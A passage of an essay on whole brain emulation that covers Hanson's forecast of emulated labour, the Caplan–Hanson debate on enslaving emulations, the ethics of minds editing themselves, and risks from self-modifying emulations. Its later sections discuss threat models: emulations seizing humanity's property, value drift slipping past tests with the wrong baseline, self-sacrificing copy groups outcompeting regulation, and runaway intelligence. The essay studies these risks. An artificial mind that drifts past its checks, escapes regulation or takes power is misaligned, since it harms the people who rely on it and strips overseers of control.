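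Hanson thinks employers would need to scan very few people, since copies of one excellent accountant could fill every accounting post in the world. He expects most emulations to be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work, though in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy he spoke of the best few hundred. He compares them to Olympic medallists and heads of state in ability and focus, and thinks they would love their jobs. The first people scanned would be at the peak of their careers, and later ones would be younger and able to learn more easily.

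Cheap copying drives down pay. Suppose an accountant costs $1 per subjective hour to run and can charge $10. People will profit by making more copies until there are so many accountants that the price falls close to the cost. Hanson estimates that nearly all wages will fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once copies of a thousand originals compete for jobs and a thousand useful mental tweaks exist. Emulations earning such wages could live in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger or illness, but most would have to work hard for at least half their waking hours.

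When most of an emulation's wage goes to hardware, rest is expensive. Employers can avoid this expense with short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs. An emulated accountant, for example, makes a copy of itself at the start of the working day. The copy does a task, which may take only a subjective hour, and then ends or retires to a much slower speed. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever the copy might have learned is lost.

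A spur has very little agency. *The Age of Em* suggests that most emulations would accept their place because they would remember agreeing to their purpose. But if an accountant agrees at nine o'clock to create a spur, she will have two successors, and by noon the one due to end may have changed her mind. Her memory of agreeing doesn't help her unless she can also withdraw the agreement. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book in *Reason*, doubts that such copies would end willingly but accepts that they would have little means to resist. A host that noticed its spurs beginning to object in their fourth hour could end them after three.

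Hanson expects some decisions to pass to a clan, his term for all the copies of one original. A clan would be legally liable for its members and regulate their behaviour, and it might negotiate their pay. An accountant could therefore have almost no say over her own work while her clan bargained with employers on roughly equal terms.

Self-modification has only a small place in this economy, because Hanson assumes that only limited tweaks will work. The Age of Em suggests that instead of curing a depressed or lovesick emulation, others might roll her back to a version from before the trouble began. This would be cheaper for an employer than letting workers adjust their own moods, and it wouldn't require understanding the brain.

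Hanson's timing assumption looks much weaker than it did in 2016. He expected other AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, but language models can already read contracts, and nobody has emulated even a mouse. If other software takes over routine office work first, firms will have much less reason to make emulations as cheap labour.

### Whether it would pay to own an emulation

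Hanson accepts that emulations could be slaves but argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning them. An employer that pays a free accountant little more than her running costs would gain little by owning her, because it would then have to pay those costs itself.

This depends on how low wages fall. Suppose the accountant costs $1 per subjective hour to run and rests for an hour for every hour she works, so each working hour costs $2. If an hour of her work sells for $2.10, an owner keeps 10 cents, which disappears if being owned makes her 5% less productive. But Hanson's estimate allows for wages of up to about $4. At that price, an owner keeps $2 and makes a profit unless being owned halves her productivity. Low wages alone would not make slavery pointless, so Hanson also needs to show that owned people do worse work.

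He tries to do so in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias that reviews the economics of slavery. He distinguishes four arrangements. Under full control, the owner dictates the slave's actions and enforces them with pain, as on a galley. Under mixed control, which was more common for domestic servants and complex jobs, the slave decides many details and keeps some income. Under debt, the debtor mostly chooses her own job and home but must make payments. Under ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the slave or her associates.

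Hanson concludes that full control would be inefficient for most jobs in an emulation economy, because those jobs would be complex and depend on motivation. Debt would give an owner most of what slavery could, with less harm to motivation. If he is right, competition would push many emulated workers towards being employees with large loans. The loans would be easy to justify, since every new copy starts out needing hardware that somebody else has bought.

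Hanson also points out that slaves have usually been a minority of the population, even where slavery was common. This is weak evidence about emulations because, by his own account, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector of the economy if slavery were legal.

### Caplan's objection and Hanson's reply

Caplan thinks owners would avoid the motivation problem by scanning people who don't mind taking orders. In his review of the book for Econlib (2016), he asked why emulations would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, modest workaholics with hardly any private life.

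Caplan later argued in more detail that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. Setting morality and law aside, he thinks the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that an owner can't tell how much each of them is able to do. With emulations, an owner could find out by running a few dozen copies of the accountant under threat of death, then demand the same output from every other copy under threat of pain. The owner would also have little reason to fear a rebellion, having chosen a docile person to copy. Caplan concludes that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves with little human personality. He doubts that they would be conscious, so he does not find the prospect terrible.

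Safety gives owners another reason to prefer docility. In another post for Econlib (2016), Caplan argues that humans would stay in charge of robot-like minds, whereas human-like emulations would probably do terrible things to the people around them. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to the review, quotes Caplan's calculation that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance per calendar year would be around 40%. That requires about 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times human, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40, and the chance would be about 18%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, but even a much smaller risk could lead a designer to give up some output for docility.

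Hanson's main reply is that docile workers are not especially productive. In the same post, he says that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical labour, and that employers who want creativity or initiative mostly use other motives. Personality researchers group docility with passivity, which tends to go with neuroticism as well as agreeableness, and Hanson notes that neurotic people are less productive. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, on Overcoming Bias, he adds that owners would put docility above other qualities only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, in which case free workers would be better value. If rebellions were rare, owners would not need to select so heavily for docility.

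The two economists also tried to measure their disagreement. Caplan checked sample pages from half of the book and judged it 80% wrong. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* gives Hanson's recount as 63%. Half of the disputed claims depended on whether emulations would be robot-like, and Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots.

But those people are free to quit, and firms have to attract them. No employer has ever been able to search the whole population for someone both brilliant and content to obey, then staff an entire company with copies of that person. If ability and docility were unrelated, about one person in a million would be in the top thousandth for both. That is 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, and Hanson's economy needs only a thousand originals. There would be fewer candidates if docile people tend to be less able, and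 many would refuse to be scanned. Still, selection on this scale would make the trade-off much milder than it is in ordinary hiring.

Hanson also replies, and repeats in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, that because the first scans destroy the brain, the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment as emulations or be killed against their will. This would probably protect the first few emulations, but it offers little protection later, because a volunteer's expectations do not bind someone who buys or steals the file ten years afterwards.

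Caplan's method of forcing emulations to work hard would also suit some jobs better than others, so coercion is a greater danger to emulations whose work is easy to score. An employer can plant faulty clauses in a pile of contracts and count how many an accountant finds, but has no similar test for an inventor, since nobody knows beforehand what she could have invented.

The two forecasts differ less in practice than they seem to. Hanson expects emulations to be more agreeable, law-abiding and devoted to work than people are now. His emulations could usually leave but would rarely want to, while Caplan's would have no choice. An employer might not notice the difference on an ordinary day, but the right to leave would protect the accountant's pay and treatment even if she never used it.

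### Choosing the original instead of editing the emulation

Both forecasts rely on choosing the right person to scan. A designer who wants a patient worker may not know how to edit a brain to make it patient, but can look for someone who is already patient. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, propose criteria for choosing the first person to scan. They are concerned with safety rather than profit, because they believe emulation will inevitably lead to superintelligence. They give little argument that this is inevitable, but their criteria are useful even if it is not.

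They would accept only volunteers aged 21 to 65 who had given informed consent. They would exclude people working on the project and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer. Borrowing from NASA's astronaut selection, they suggest a training period in which the team gets to know the candidates and the candidates can change their minds. The chosen person should be a competent researcher who dislikes conflict and has long been happy with life. They favour someone who values achievement, stimulation, self-direction and concern for others more than power and tradition, all taken from a standard psychological list of ten basic values.

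Some of these criteria are hard to combine. Feygin and colleagues want someone self-directed, meaning independent in thought and action, but also someone with passive characteristics. They favour self-direction because research links it to well-being. An employer looking for a supervised worker would probably drop self-direction and keep the dislike of conflict.

When a team chooses whom to emulate based on the person's goals, the choice works only if the emulation keeps those goals. Feygin and colleagues assume that the emulation inherits its original's traits and that its own experiences will keep shaping it. The longer it runs, the less the team can rely on inherited traits to preserve the goals it selected for.

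An emulated accountant's circumstances would change abruptly. Her original may have been easygoing because she had a secure salary and a happy home. The emulation wakes up without a body, perhaps legally dead, and learns that a company can copy her. Some of her goals may lose their point even though nothing in her brain has changed. If she used to work to support her daughter, she may find that the daughter has inherited everything and does not regard the emulation as her mother. At 1,000 times human speed, she would live with this for ten subjective years in under four days. A year of interviews with the original could not show how she would respond, because nobody has been in that position.

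However, adult personalities are fairly stable, and people remain recognisably themselves after bereavement and even prison. An employer could also limit how much an emulation changes by testing her soon after the transfer, saving her state, and running each working copy from that save for only a short time. This gives employers a reason to use short-lived copies even when hardware is cheap. They would lose everything the copies learned, but they would have a worker with known goals and would not need to edit her brain.

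### When customers want agency

If other software takes over routine work, a larger share of emulations may be made for people who want more than cheap labour. A publisher that emulates a novelist, for example, can't specify the book in advance, so it has to let her choose a subject, throw away a year's work and ignore suggestions. It might let her darken her own mood to write a particular chapter, since it can read the result and restore her earlier state if the chapter is bad. The publisher could allow all of this and still not let her leave or keep the royalties.

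Companionship depends more on the power to refuse, since many people would not value affection from someone who had no choice about giving it. A company could design an artificial companion that claims to want freedom when asked but never acts on the claim. This would be harder with an emulation of a particular person. A widower who pays for an emulation of his wife wants her as she was, and she would probably have objected to being anyone's property. If the emulation is faithful, she may ask for money of her own or decline to see him. He wants her to have that freedom even though he is paying in the hope that she will stay with him. The company could instead offer him a mind designed to be content with serving him, but it would not be a faithful emulation of his wife.

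Emulations would probably ask for more than their designers had planned to give. Friends and relatives would find it hard to tell an emulated person they knew that she could not own anything. A court might decide that existing laws already covered emulations, or a government might find it convenient to let them own property and sign contracts, as companies do. These rights would be difficult to take away, and a large population of fast-working emulations might eventually outvote or outspend everyone else. Designers and governments who foresaw this would have a reason to refuse even small concessions at the start.

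People who pay for their own emulation would probably get the widest permissions. They are buying a longer life, and a provider that locked their settings and owned their copies would find few customers. But their bargaining power is greatest before the scan. Afterwards the host has the only running copy, and a customer who has spent her savings on the procedure may have to work to pay for her hardware on the same terms as any other emulated worker. Before the scan, a careful customer would want the encryption keys to her files, enough money in trust to keep her running, and a contract with a second host.

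## The argument for a right to change one's own mind

A customer who bargains well before her scan might obtain the keys to her own files. Most emulated workers would have much less to bargain with, so their claim to change themselves would have to be a moral one. The simplest case for it starts from what people may already do to their own minds:

- Competent adults may alter their own mental functioning, within limits.
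- A faithful emulation of a competent adult is like that adult in the ways that matter to this freedom.
- Being made of software is not by itself a reason to treat her differently.
- She therefore has the same freedom, within comparable limits.

### Where the premises come from

In a 2001 talk, Anders Sandberg, co-author of the emulation roadmap, defended the freedom of adults to alter themselves. In the published version, *Morphological Freedom* (Sandberg 2013), he derives it from more familiar rights. People have a right to live and to seek happiness, and because they disagree about what happiness is, they need freedom to pursue it in their own ways. That freedom is of little use to someone whose body another person controls, so people also need a right to their own bodies, including a right to change them. Sandberg sees no dividing line between body and mind. He argues that freedom of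 thought "implies a freedom of brain activity", and that a ban on changing the brain's structure would keep people from mental states they could otherwise reach.

Some legal scholars make a similar claim, which they call cognitive liberty. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, quote Christoph Bublitz's definition, which covers using tools that act on the brain to alter one's mental states, and refusing to use them. Supporters regard this liberty as the basis of most others, since someone who has lost control of her thoughts can hardly speak or worship freely. Blitz (2010), in *Freedom of Thought for the Extended Mind*, argues that reshaping one's thinking biologically is one form of a broader "freedom of mind", which belongs to individuals rather than government officials.

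The premise about software comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Under their principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They compare rejecting this principle to racism, because they think a mind's material matters morally no more than skin colour. Under a companion principle, a being's origin doesn't affect its moral status either, so an emulation would not lose moral status just because a company had made her on purpose.

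Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that their principle does not imply that a computer could be conscious. Someone who thinks only living tissue can feel could accept the principle and still reject the argument, because she would deny that the emulation has the same experience as a person. The premise about software is therefore easy to accept but gives the argument little support. Defenders mainly have to show that the emulation is like a competent adult, and showing that it has moral status is not enough to do that.

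### Being left alone and being free to change

The case for a right not to have one's mind edited by other people is stronger than the case for a right to edit it oneself. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) imagine a barista who secretly puts a mild antidepressant in a gloomy customer's coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. Secretly giving a wheezy customer an asthma drug seems less seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way, although it interferes with the body about as much. One explanation is that we have a separate duty not to interfere with other people's minds. Douglas and Forsberg aren't convinced that such arguments ultimately justify a legal right, but the example does support a moral one. An employer who secretly raised the emulated accountant's mood before a long night of work on leases would be doing much the same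 thing as the barista.

The example does not show what the customer may put in his own coffee. In most countries, nobody may take a woman's kidney without her consent, but she may not sell it either. Similarly, a designer could lock the accountant's files against everyone, including her, which would protect her completely from other people's edits but prevent her from making her own. Ienca and Andorno recognise both sides of cognitive liberty but defend only the right to refuse. Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, whose work Douglas and Forsberg discuss, include both in a right to "mental self-determination", with the freedom to shape one's own thoughts as its "positive dimension".

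Sandberg gives a political reason for defending the right to change oneself together with the right to stay the same. He imagines an official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, some of whom have built their lives and self-image around their disability. If the law protects them only because the public fears new treatments, support for it will fade as the treatments become familiar. People who want to use the treatments themselves have a lasting reason to support a right that covers both choices. This may be good strategy, but it doesn't show that either right implies the other.

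The right Sandberg describes also gives nobody a duty to help. This matters relatively little to a human being, who can drink coffee or take up meditation without anyone's assistance. But an emulation needs her host's hardware, and probably her designer's tools, to edit her mind directly. The value of her right therefore depends on whether locking her out of the files that make up her mind counts as interference or as a refusal to help. It looks like interference to me only if she has some claim to those files, and a person with moral status surely has one. Building her an editing program would be help, so on this reading the accountant could demand access to her files but not the program.

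Even the right to be left alone has critics. *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying* argues that devices acting on the brain are not relevantly different from the ordinary ways people affect one another's minds. A rule that forbade the devices might therefore also forbid ordinary influence, and so restrict everyone else's freedom to think and speak. One reply, suggested by Douglas and Forsberg, is that the size of an effect and the means of producing it both matter. They doubt that a persuasive argument infringes anyone's mental integrity, even if it changes her mind a great deal. On this view, a colleague could try to persuade the accountant that leases are interesting, but could not adjust her reward circuits to make her think so.

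### Whether the human freedom carries over

One objection is that humans have no general freedom to alter their minds. Sandberg conceded this in a mailing-list reply two months after his talk, writing that laws vary but governments heavily regulate changes to the body. Defenders can answer that the premise is about what people are morally entitled to do, not what governments allow. Most governments also let adults alter their minds with alcohol, psychotherapy or years of monastic life.

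Still, this objection leaves a fairly modest freedom. Sandberg's talk covers only informed, consenting adults, and it sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a difficult special case. His argument therefore supports an accountant's wish for a better memory more strongly than a wish to be made to love contracts.

Sandberg says more about limits in his later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, which uses P. D. Hopkins's analysis of three possible grounds for a right to enhancement. If the right rests on autonomy, it cannot cover changes that undermine autonomy. If it rests on a person's interests, it excludes changes that defeat them, as a permanent loss of intelligence nearly always would. If it rests on human nature, and changing oneself is central to that nature, a person may remove anything except her ability to go on changing.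 A critical article in The New Atlantis described morphological freedom as an attempt to push liberalism to its logical extreme. That description fits Sandberg's earlier talk, which calls overruling the right "never acceptable", better than it fits the chapter, which accepts that other moral duties limit the right.

An emulation could also change herself much more deeply and quickly than a human can. Someone who joins a strange church usually takes months to do it, which gives her friends time to object. The accountant could change her temperament between two contracts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's own work adds to this difficulty, because they warn that many ordinary moral rules depend on ordinary circumstances. Their example is the freedom to have as many children as one likes. It works among people who take years to raise a child, but an emulation who wanted a huge clan could copy herself in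 minutes, and her copies would want the same. The freedom to alter one's mind may similarly depend on the change being slow and difficult.

Defenders can reply that the differences between emulations and humans justify different limits on self-modification rather than a ban, and that some of these differences favour emulations. For example, an emulation could be restored from a backup made before a failed edit, while a surgeon cannot restore a patient to her state before a failed operation. That seems right, but an emulation that starts out like a competent adult, as a good copy would, may not stay that way. An edit that damages her judgement makes her less like a competent adult, and so weakens her claim to choose the next edit.

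### Whether the same person wakes up

If a large edit replaced the accountant with someone else, her consent would not be that person's. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025) examine this problem for brain stimulation of convicted offenders in *The Negative Dimension*. They begin with John Locke, who on some readings held that a person persists for as long as she remembers her earlier experiences. This view leads to a contradiction. An old man may remember his middle age but not his youth, although in middle age he did remember his youth. He would then be the same person as the middle-aged man, who was the same person as the youth, but not the same person as the youth.

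Derek Parfit avoided the contradiction by using overlapping chains of memories, beliefs, desires and intentions. On his account, a person continues if enough of these connections hold from each day to the next. He defined "enough" as at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people.

Suppose that an ordinary day preserves 100 such connections, and the accountant has an edit that replaces 60 of them overnight. With only 40 left, she ceases to exist by Parfit's standard. If she instead replaces 30 of those 60 on Monday night and the other 30 on Tuesday night, 70 connections hold across each night and she survives. Both routes leave the same 40 original features. A designer therefore can't use Parfit's threshold to decide which final states are acceptable, although it gives a reason to prefer gradual edits.

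Most realistic edits would fall well short of the threshold. Ligthart and colleagues cite Jonathan Pugh's argument that even deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes implanted in the brain, is unlikely to have effects wide enough to end a person. But patients do report disturbing changes. In one study that Ienca and Andorno cite, more than half felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. Ligthart and colleagues describe a man with Tourette's syndrome who, a year after his operation, took on a childlike identity when doctors strengthened the stimulation. When they lowered it, he returned to normal and could not remember the episode.

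Marya Schechtman's account of narrative identity may describe such cases better. She thinks that people form their identities by organising their experiences into a life story, and that a trait belongs to someone if it has a place in her story. On this view, the accountant might be able to fit a large edit into her story if she remembers wanting it and why, while a much smaller edit could leave her estranged from herself if her employer made it without telling her. This gives emulations a practical reason to record why they chose an edit, in a file that the edit does not change.

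### Approval that the edit itself produces

An emulation may sincerely approve of an edit to her mind only because the edit made her approve. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the killings and not want them to happen. If someone had slipped him the pill, he might have been glad of it afterwards, but his gladness would not be evidence that the pill was good for him.

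Relying only on prior consent has a different problem. Sandberg reports Bostrom's argument that some ways of living may have value that people cannot recognise until they know them properly. An accountant who has never enjoyed music might refuse an edit that she would have been right to accept.

Later approval is probably good evidence when the edit didn't change the faculties that produce it. If the accountant asks for faster reading and says a month later that she likes it, we have little reason to doubt her. If she asks for contentment, her later contentment shows only that the edit worked. The same problem arises with education and parenthood, which also change the values by which people later judge them. But a student can examine the reasons she is given and leave halfway through the course, whereas a direct edit could install the conclusion without the reasons.

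### Consent under competition

An emulation who would lose her livelihood by refusing an edit can be pressured into accepting it without force. Sandberg notes a small-scale version of this in science, where researchers who experiment on themselves may put pressure on colleagues in the same team. He also discusses Dale Carrico's objection that a right merely to be left alone is too weak, because real consent depends on conditions such as trustworthy information, healthcare and a guaranteed income. Sandberg regards this largely as the familiar dispute between liberals and social democrats over who should pay for what.

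The dispute is more serious for an emulation, because her wage may pay for the hardware that keeps her running. If she loses her job for refusing an edit, she might be paused, whereas a human accountant who loses hers for refusing a stimulant can still think while she looks for another. Defenders of a free market in edits could reply that people often take unpleasant jobs because they need money, and that banning the edit might leave her with no job. This reply is reasonable when the edit adds a skill, but weaker when it removes her objection to the job, because she would then no longer want better terms.

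A survey that Sandberg cites suggests a way to notice such pressure. Between 35% and 54% of students were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory and mathematical ability, but only 13% would enhance empathy and 9% kindness. People seem to want to improve their abilities without changing who they are. If most emulated accountants were changing what they cared about, we should suspect that they had little choice.

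### Four hard cases

Suppose the accountant's husband has died and she wants an edit to remove her grief. If the edit reduced the pain enough for her to sleep, it would resemble treatments that people already use, and the argument covers it fairly easily. An edit that stopped her caring about him would change her values. She might be competent to choose it and still give up something she would have wanted to keep when calmer. Most grief eases without treatment. If she runs fast, waiting to see whether hers does would take almost no time for her employer, but she would have to live through every day of it.

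Suppose an emulated accountant's employer prefers accountants who never want a Sunday off, and she asks to have her wish for leisure removed so that she can keep her job. Sandberg suggests testing risky self-experiments by asking whether the person would still go ahead if a professional could supervise and relieve all the pain, which would distinguish people who want the result from people who want the pain. Similarly, we can ask whether the accountant would still want the edit if her job were safe without it. If she would, perhaps because she has always found Sundays dull, the decision is plausibly hers. Otherwise, her request mostly reflects her employer's wishes. Refusing the edit without protecting her income could still leave her worse off, and the argument for self-modification does not solve that problem.

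She might instead want to protect herself from later edits. Before taking the job, she could lock her love for her daughter so that no future version of her could remove it. Some psychiatric patients do something similar with a self-binding directive, which asks in advance for treatment they may refuse when ill. A case report published in 2026 describes the use of such a directive. But the patient's later refusal comes from an illness, while the accountant's later wish to remove the lock might come from twenty subjective years of experience. Sandberg considers the freedom to change oneself inalienable because it is so closely tied to being a person. If he is right, she cannot validly impose a permanent lock on herself. A lock that opened after a year's notice would still protect her from a bad week or a sudden threat from her employer.

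Finally, she might want to try an edit on a copy before making it herself. This looks like the caution that defenders recommend, but one person chooses the edit and another undergoes it. In self-experimentation, by contrast, the researcher understands the risks and has chosen to take them. The copy remembers planning to test the edit on someone else, not agreeing to undergo it herself. Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave open what happens to personal identity when two copies run side by side. But if the copy can suffer and object, she has as good a claim as the accountant to decide what happens to her own brain.

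The accountant would therefore have to ask for the copy's consent after waking her and before making the edit, and accept a refusal. If the copy refused, the accountant would also need to pay for her hardware, perhaps indefinitely. Otherwise the accountant could keep making copies until one agreed. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of agreeing, 20 copies would give an 88% chance of at least one volunteer, and no single refusal would stop the trial. It would usually be better for the accountant to save her own state and try the edit on herself. She could still lose the trial period if she were restored to the saved state, but the person taking the risk would be the one who hoped to benefit.

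### Conditions that defenders could accept

Defenders of self-modification could accept many conditions on it without giving up their argument. Some of these conditions already appear in writing about human beings, and others are inferences from the problems above.

| Condition | What it would mean for the accountant | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | She understands the edit and can refuse it | Sandberg's talk |
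| Preserved autonomy | She can still reason and change her mind afterwards | Sandberg's later chapter |
| Responsible handling of risk | She takes precautions and accepts expert help | Sandberg's later chapter |
| Outside review | A board treats her like any other research volunteer and may require follow-up | London and London on human self-experimenters, as Sandberg reports |
| Secure income and good information | She keeps running if she says no | Carrico on changes to the human body, as Sandberg reports |
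| Reversibility | She saves her state first and agrees on a trial period | Inferred |
| Waiting period | She asks again after a delay | Inferred |
| Independent advice | Her adviser works for neither her employer nor her host | Inferred, partly from Carrico |
| Consent from trial copies | Each copy can refuse and go on running | Inferred |

Reversibility is hard to require. Rollback is a good remedy only in the first few days, while there is little to erase. The edited accountant may also refuse it, and restoring her against her will would break the rule against editing people without their consent, unless the edit had left her incompetent to decide. Her best option is probably to agree beforehand on a short trial and on who will judge her competence when it ends. Some people would object to requiring reversibility at all. Sandberg says tattoos and other body modifications would lose most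 of their meaning if they were reversible, and an emulation might feel the same about a commitment she had built into her own mind.

A waiting period can be measured in clock time or in the emulation's subjective time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky state, but don't argue for, the principle that subjective time is what counts when the length of an experience matters morally. At 400 times human speed, a week of clock time would be 2,800 subjective days, or more than seven and a half years. A subjective week would last about 25 minutes, which is too short for a human adviser to read the file. The simplest solution is for the host to run the accountant at human speed while she waits, so that she and her adviser have the same week to think about the decision.

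## Dangers to others from self-modifying emulations

An emulated accountant could meet all of these conditions and still become dangerous to other people. She could understand an edit, wait a week, take independent advice, and end up slightly less bothered by fraud, a change her clients never agreed to. If her employer then made a thousand copies of her, a flaw that would be minor in one person could affect the accounts of hundreds of companies.

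People who want to restrict self-modification for the sake of others have four main worries: that emulations' values will drift, that competition will favour the wrong copies, that their intelligence will grow out of control, and that they will tamper with their own motivation. Nobody can test these worries on an emulation, so most of the disagreement is about the premises.

### Value drift

The argument from value drift has three premises:

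- Any edit to a mind has some chance of changing what it cares about without anyone noticing.
- An emulation that may edit itself freely will make many edits.
- An emulation whose values have shifted may harm people who relied on the old ones.

Suppose each edit independently has a 1% chance of causing an unnoticed shift in the accountant's values. The chance that 200 edits cause no shift is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one shift is about 87%. That chance first exceeds 50% at the 69th edit.

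The 1% figure is an assumption, because nobody has edited a human mind in software. If it were 0.1%, the chance of at least one shift over 200 edits would be about 18%. A shift might also be harmless. If the figure were 1% but only one shift in ten made the accountant a threat to others, the chance of a dangerous shift would also be about 18%.

The assumption that the edits are independent is also doubtful. Suppose the accountant makes all 200 edits with the same software, and there is a 1% chance that the software has a fault that alters her values every time she uses it. Each edit still has a 1% chance of shifting her values, but the chance that any of the 200 does so is also 1%, because the software either has the fault or doesn't. If instead each edit uses up some of the brain's tolerance for change, as Yudkowsky's argument about human brains implies, the 200th edit would be riskier than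 the first, and the 87% estimate would be too low.

If the accountant were tested after each edit, and the test caught nine in ten of the shifts that people would otherwise miss, rolling back each one would cut the chance per edit to 0.1% and the total to 18%. Alternatively, the host could restore her to her original state after every 20 edits. Each run of 20 would then have an 18% chance of a shift. Over ten runs at least one shift would still be 87% likely, but it would last only until the next restoration.

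A test can also miss drift if it uses the wrong baseline. Suppose each edit moves an emulation's values one unit in the same direction on some scale, and testers raise the alarm at a shift of five units. If they compare each version only with the one before, the values can move 200 units over 200 edits without an alarm. Comparing each version with the first would raise the alarm at the fifth edit. Even if each edit moved the values randomly up or down the scale, they would typically be about 14 units from where they started after 200 edits, nearly three times the limit.

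Opponents of restriction can reply that minds drift without any editing. An accountant who spent most nights of a year running at 400 times human speed would probably change a good deal, and a ban on editing would not prevent that. Some drift is also improvement. If an eighteenth-century slaveholder had been emulated and forbidden to change his values, he would still believe in slavery today.

Supporters of restriction could fairly answer that slow change in humans gives other people time to notice and object. But if an emulation ran at 400 times human speed, even its ordinary changes of mind would look sudden to everyone else, so this argument supports limiting speed as much as limiting edits.

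### Selection among copies

The values of a population of emulations can shift even if no individual's values do, because some copies multiply faster than others. This requires that copies differ, through edits or experience, that they pass their differences on to their own copies, and that some differences lead to more copying. The traits that spread this way may be bad for everyone else.

Suppose 1% of emulated accountants have had an edit that makes them indifferent to whether a client is honest. Dishonest clients like them, so they multiply 10% faster per generation than the rest. The ratio of edited to unedited accountants starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The edited accountants become the majority in generation 49, when 1.1^n first exceeds 99.

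After 25 generations the indifferent accountants would still be only about 10% of the population, so a regulator who looked halfway through might see little to worry about. If hosts decided once a week which accountants to copy, the indifferent ones would be the majority in less than a year.

The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant and that copies inherit the edit perfectly. With an advantage of 1% instead of 10%, the same change would take 462 generations, but edited copies would still eventually predominate. A regulator could prevent this by removing the advantage, for example by charging a fee for each indifferent copy equal to its extra earnings. Approving edits one at a time would be less reliable, because an edit can look harmless in one accountant and become a problem only when it is common.

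Selection might also favour a willingness to die for one's fellow copies. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He calls such a group a superorganism, a term biologists use for ant colonies, and thinks it would have several advantages over emulations who want to keep living.

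The most immediate advantage is productivity. Shulman thinks that starting a rested copy for each task, and deleting it afterwards, might multiply output severalfold when tasks take less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best as a template for the next round and delete the others. It could test brain edits in the same way. Shulman expects most edits to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, so only a group free to delete its failures could realistically search for the few that help.

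Members could also trust one another unusually well. Copies made from one thoroughly tested save would start with the same loyalties and would agree to be deleted before experience could change them, which would protect the group from value drift. A group that had developed a better accountant could also keep its profits high by limiting the number of copies it made of her, whereas a firm with self-interested workers would need courts to stop the workers or pirates from making more.

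Once competition has pushed wages close to the cost of hardware, a superorganism with even a modest advantage would be able to outbid other emulations for computers. Emulations that refused deletion might be unable to pay for the hardware they run on. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could become a large majority in an unregulated market.

Shulman thinks the necessary attitudes already exist. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. As Shulman notes, the survey asked about a person's future self, not a sister copy. But a soldier who would die for her country might do so any number of times if other copies could take up her life and commitments.

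Selfish people might also end up with selfless copies. Suppose the accountant cares only about her future selves and is about to become two copies. She cares equally about both, so she does best if each cares as much about the other as about itself. Before copying herself, she therefore has a reason to change what her successors will want.

### What competition would do to regulation

A country could forbid all this, but Shulman doubts the ban would last. He borrows Hanson's idea that an emulation economy might double every few weeks. Suppose two countries' economies start at the same size, and the permissive country's doubles every four weeks while the stricter country's doubles every five. After a year, the permissive country's economy would be about six times as large. The stricter country might drop its rules to keep up, or the permissive country might impose its own values on it by force.

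Shulman also thinks superorganisms would be more willing to go to war. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack but likely to lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. For people who care about their own survival, attacking means a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its dead members using the hardware it captured, so it would treat the loss much like the routine deletion of its members. He concludes that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless a sufficiently strong form of global governance, which Bostrom calls a singleton, controlled the competition.

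The same loyalty could help to build a singleton. Two rival states could form joint teams of inspectors from copies that each side trusts, and let them search both countries for forbidden weapons or experiments. Regularly restoring the inspectors to a saved state would erase any secrets they had learned, and each inspector could independently warn the world about a violation. But a government could also assign a loyal copy to watch each resident, and Shulman accepts that this might lead to a permanent tyranny. He recommends choosing, testing and bringing up the first emulations carefully, so that whatever groups they form start with benevolent values.

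The forecast depends heavily on emulations doing most of the work in an economy. If other software does it more cheaply, a country would give up much less by protecting emulations from deletion, and regulators would face less pressure. Shulman's superorganisms also get most of their advantages from copying, saving and deleting, which are run-time settings. Most of his argument would still apply if a law stopped emulations from editing their brains but let hosts copy and delete them at will.

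### Runaway improvement

The philosopher David Chalmers examined how human-level machines might lead to minds far beyond our own. In the terms of Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, AI is an artificial mind at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is one more intelligent than any person. AI++ exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His reasoning gives the following argument for restricting emulations:

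- An emulation would be about as intelligent as the person it came from.
- With its help, somebody could produce a mind more intelligent than any person.
- Such a mind would be better at designing minds, and would produce a still better one, and so on.
- If any powerful mind in the series had the wrong values, the result could be disastrous for people.

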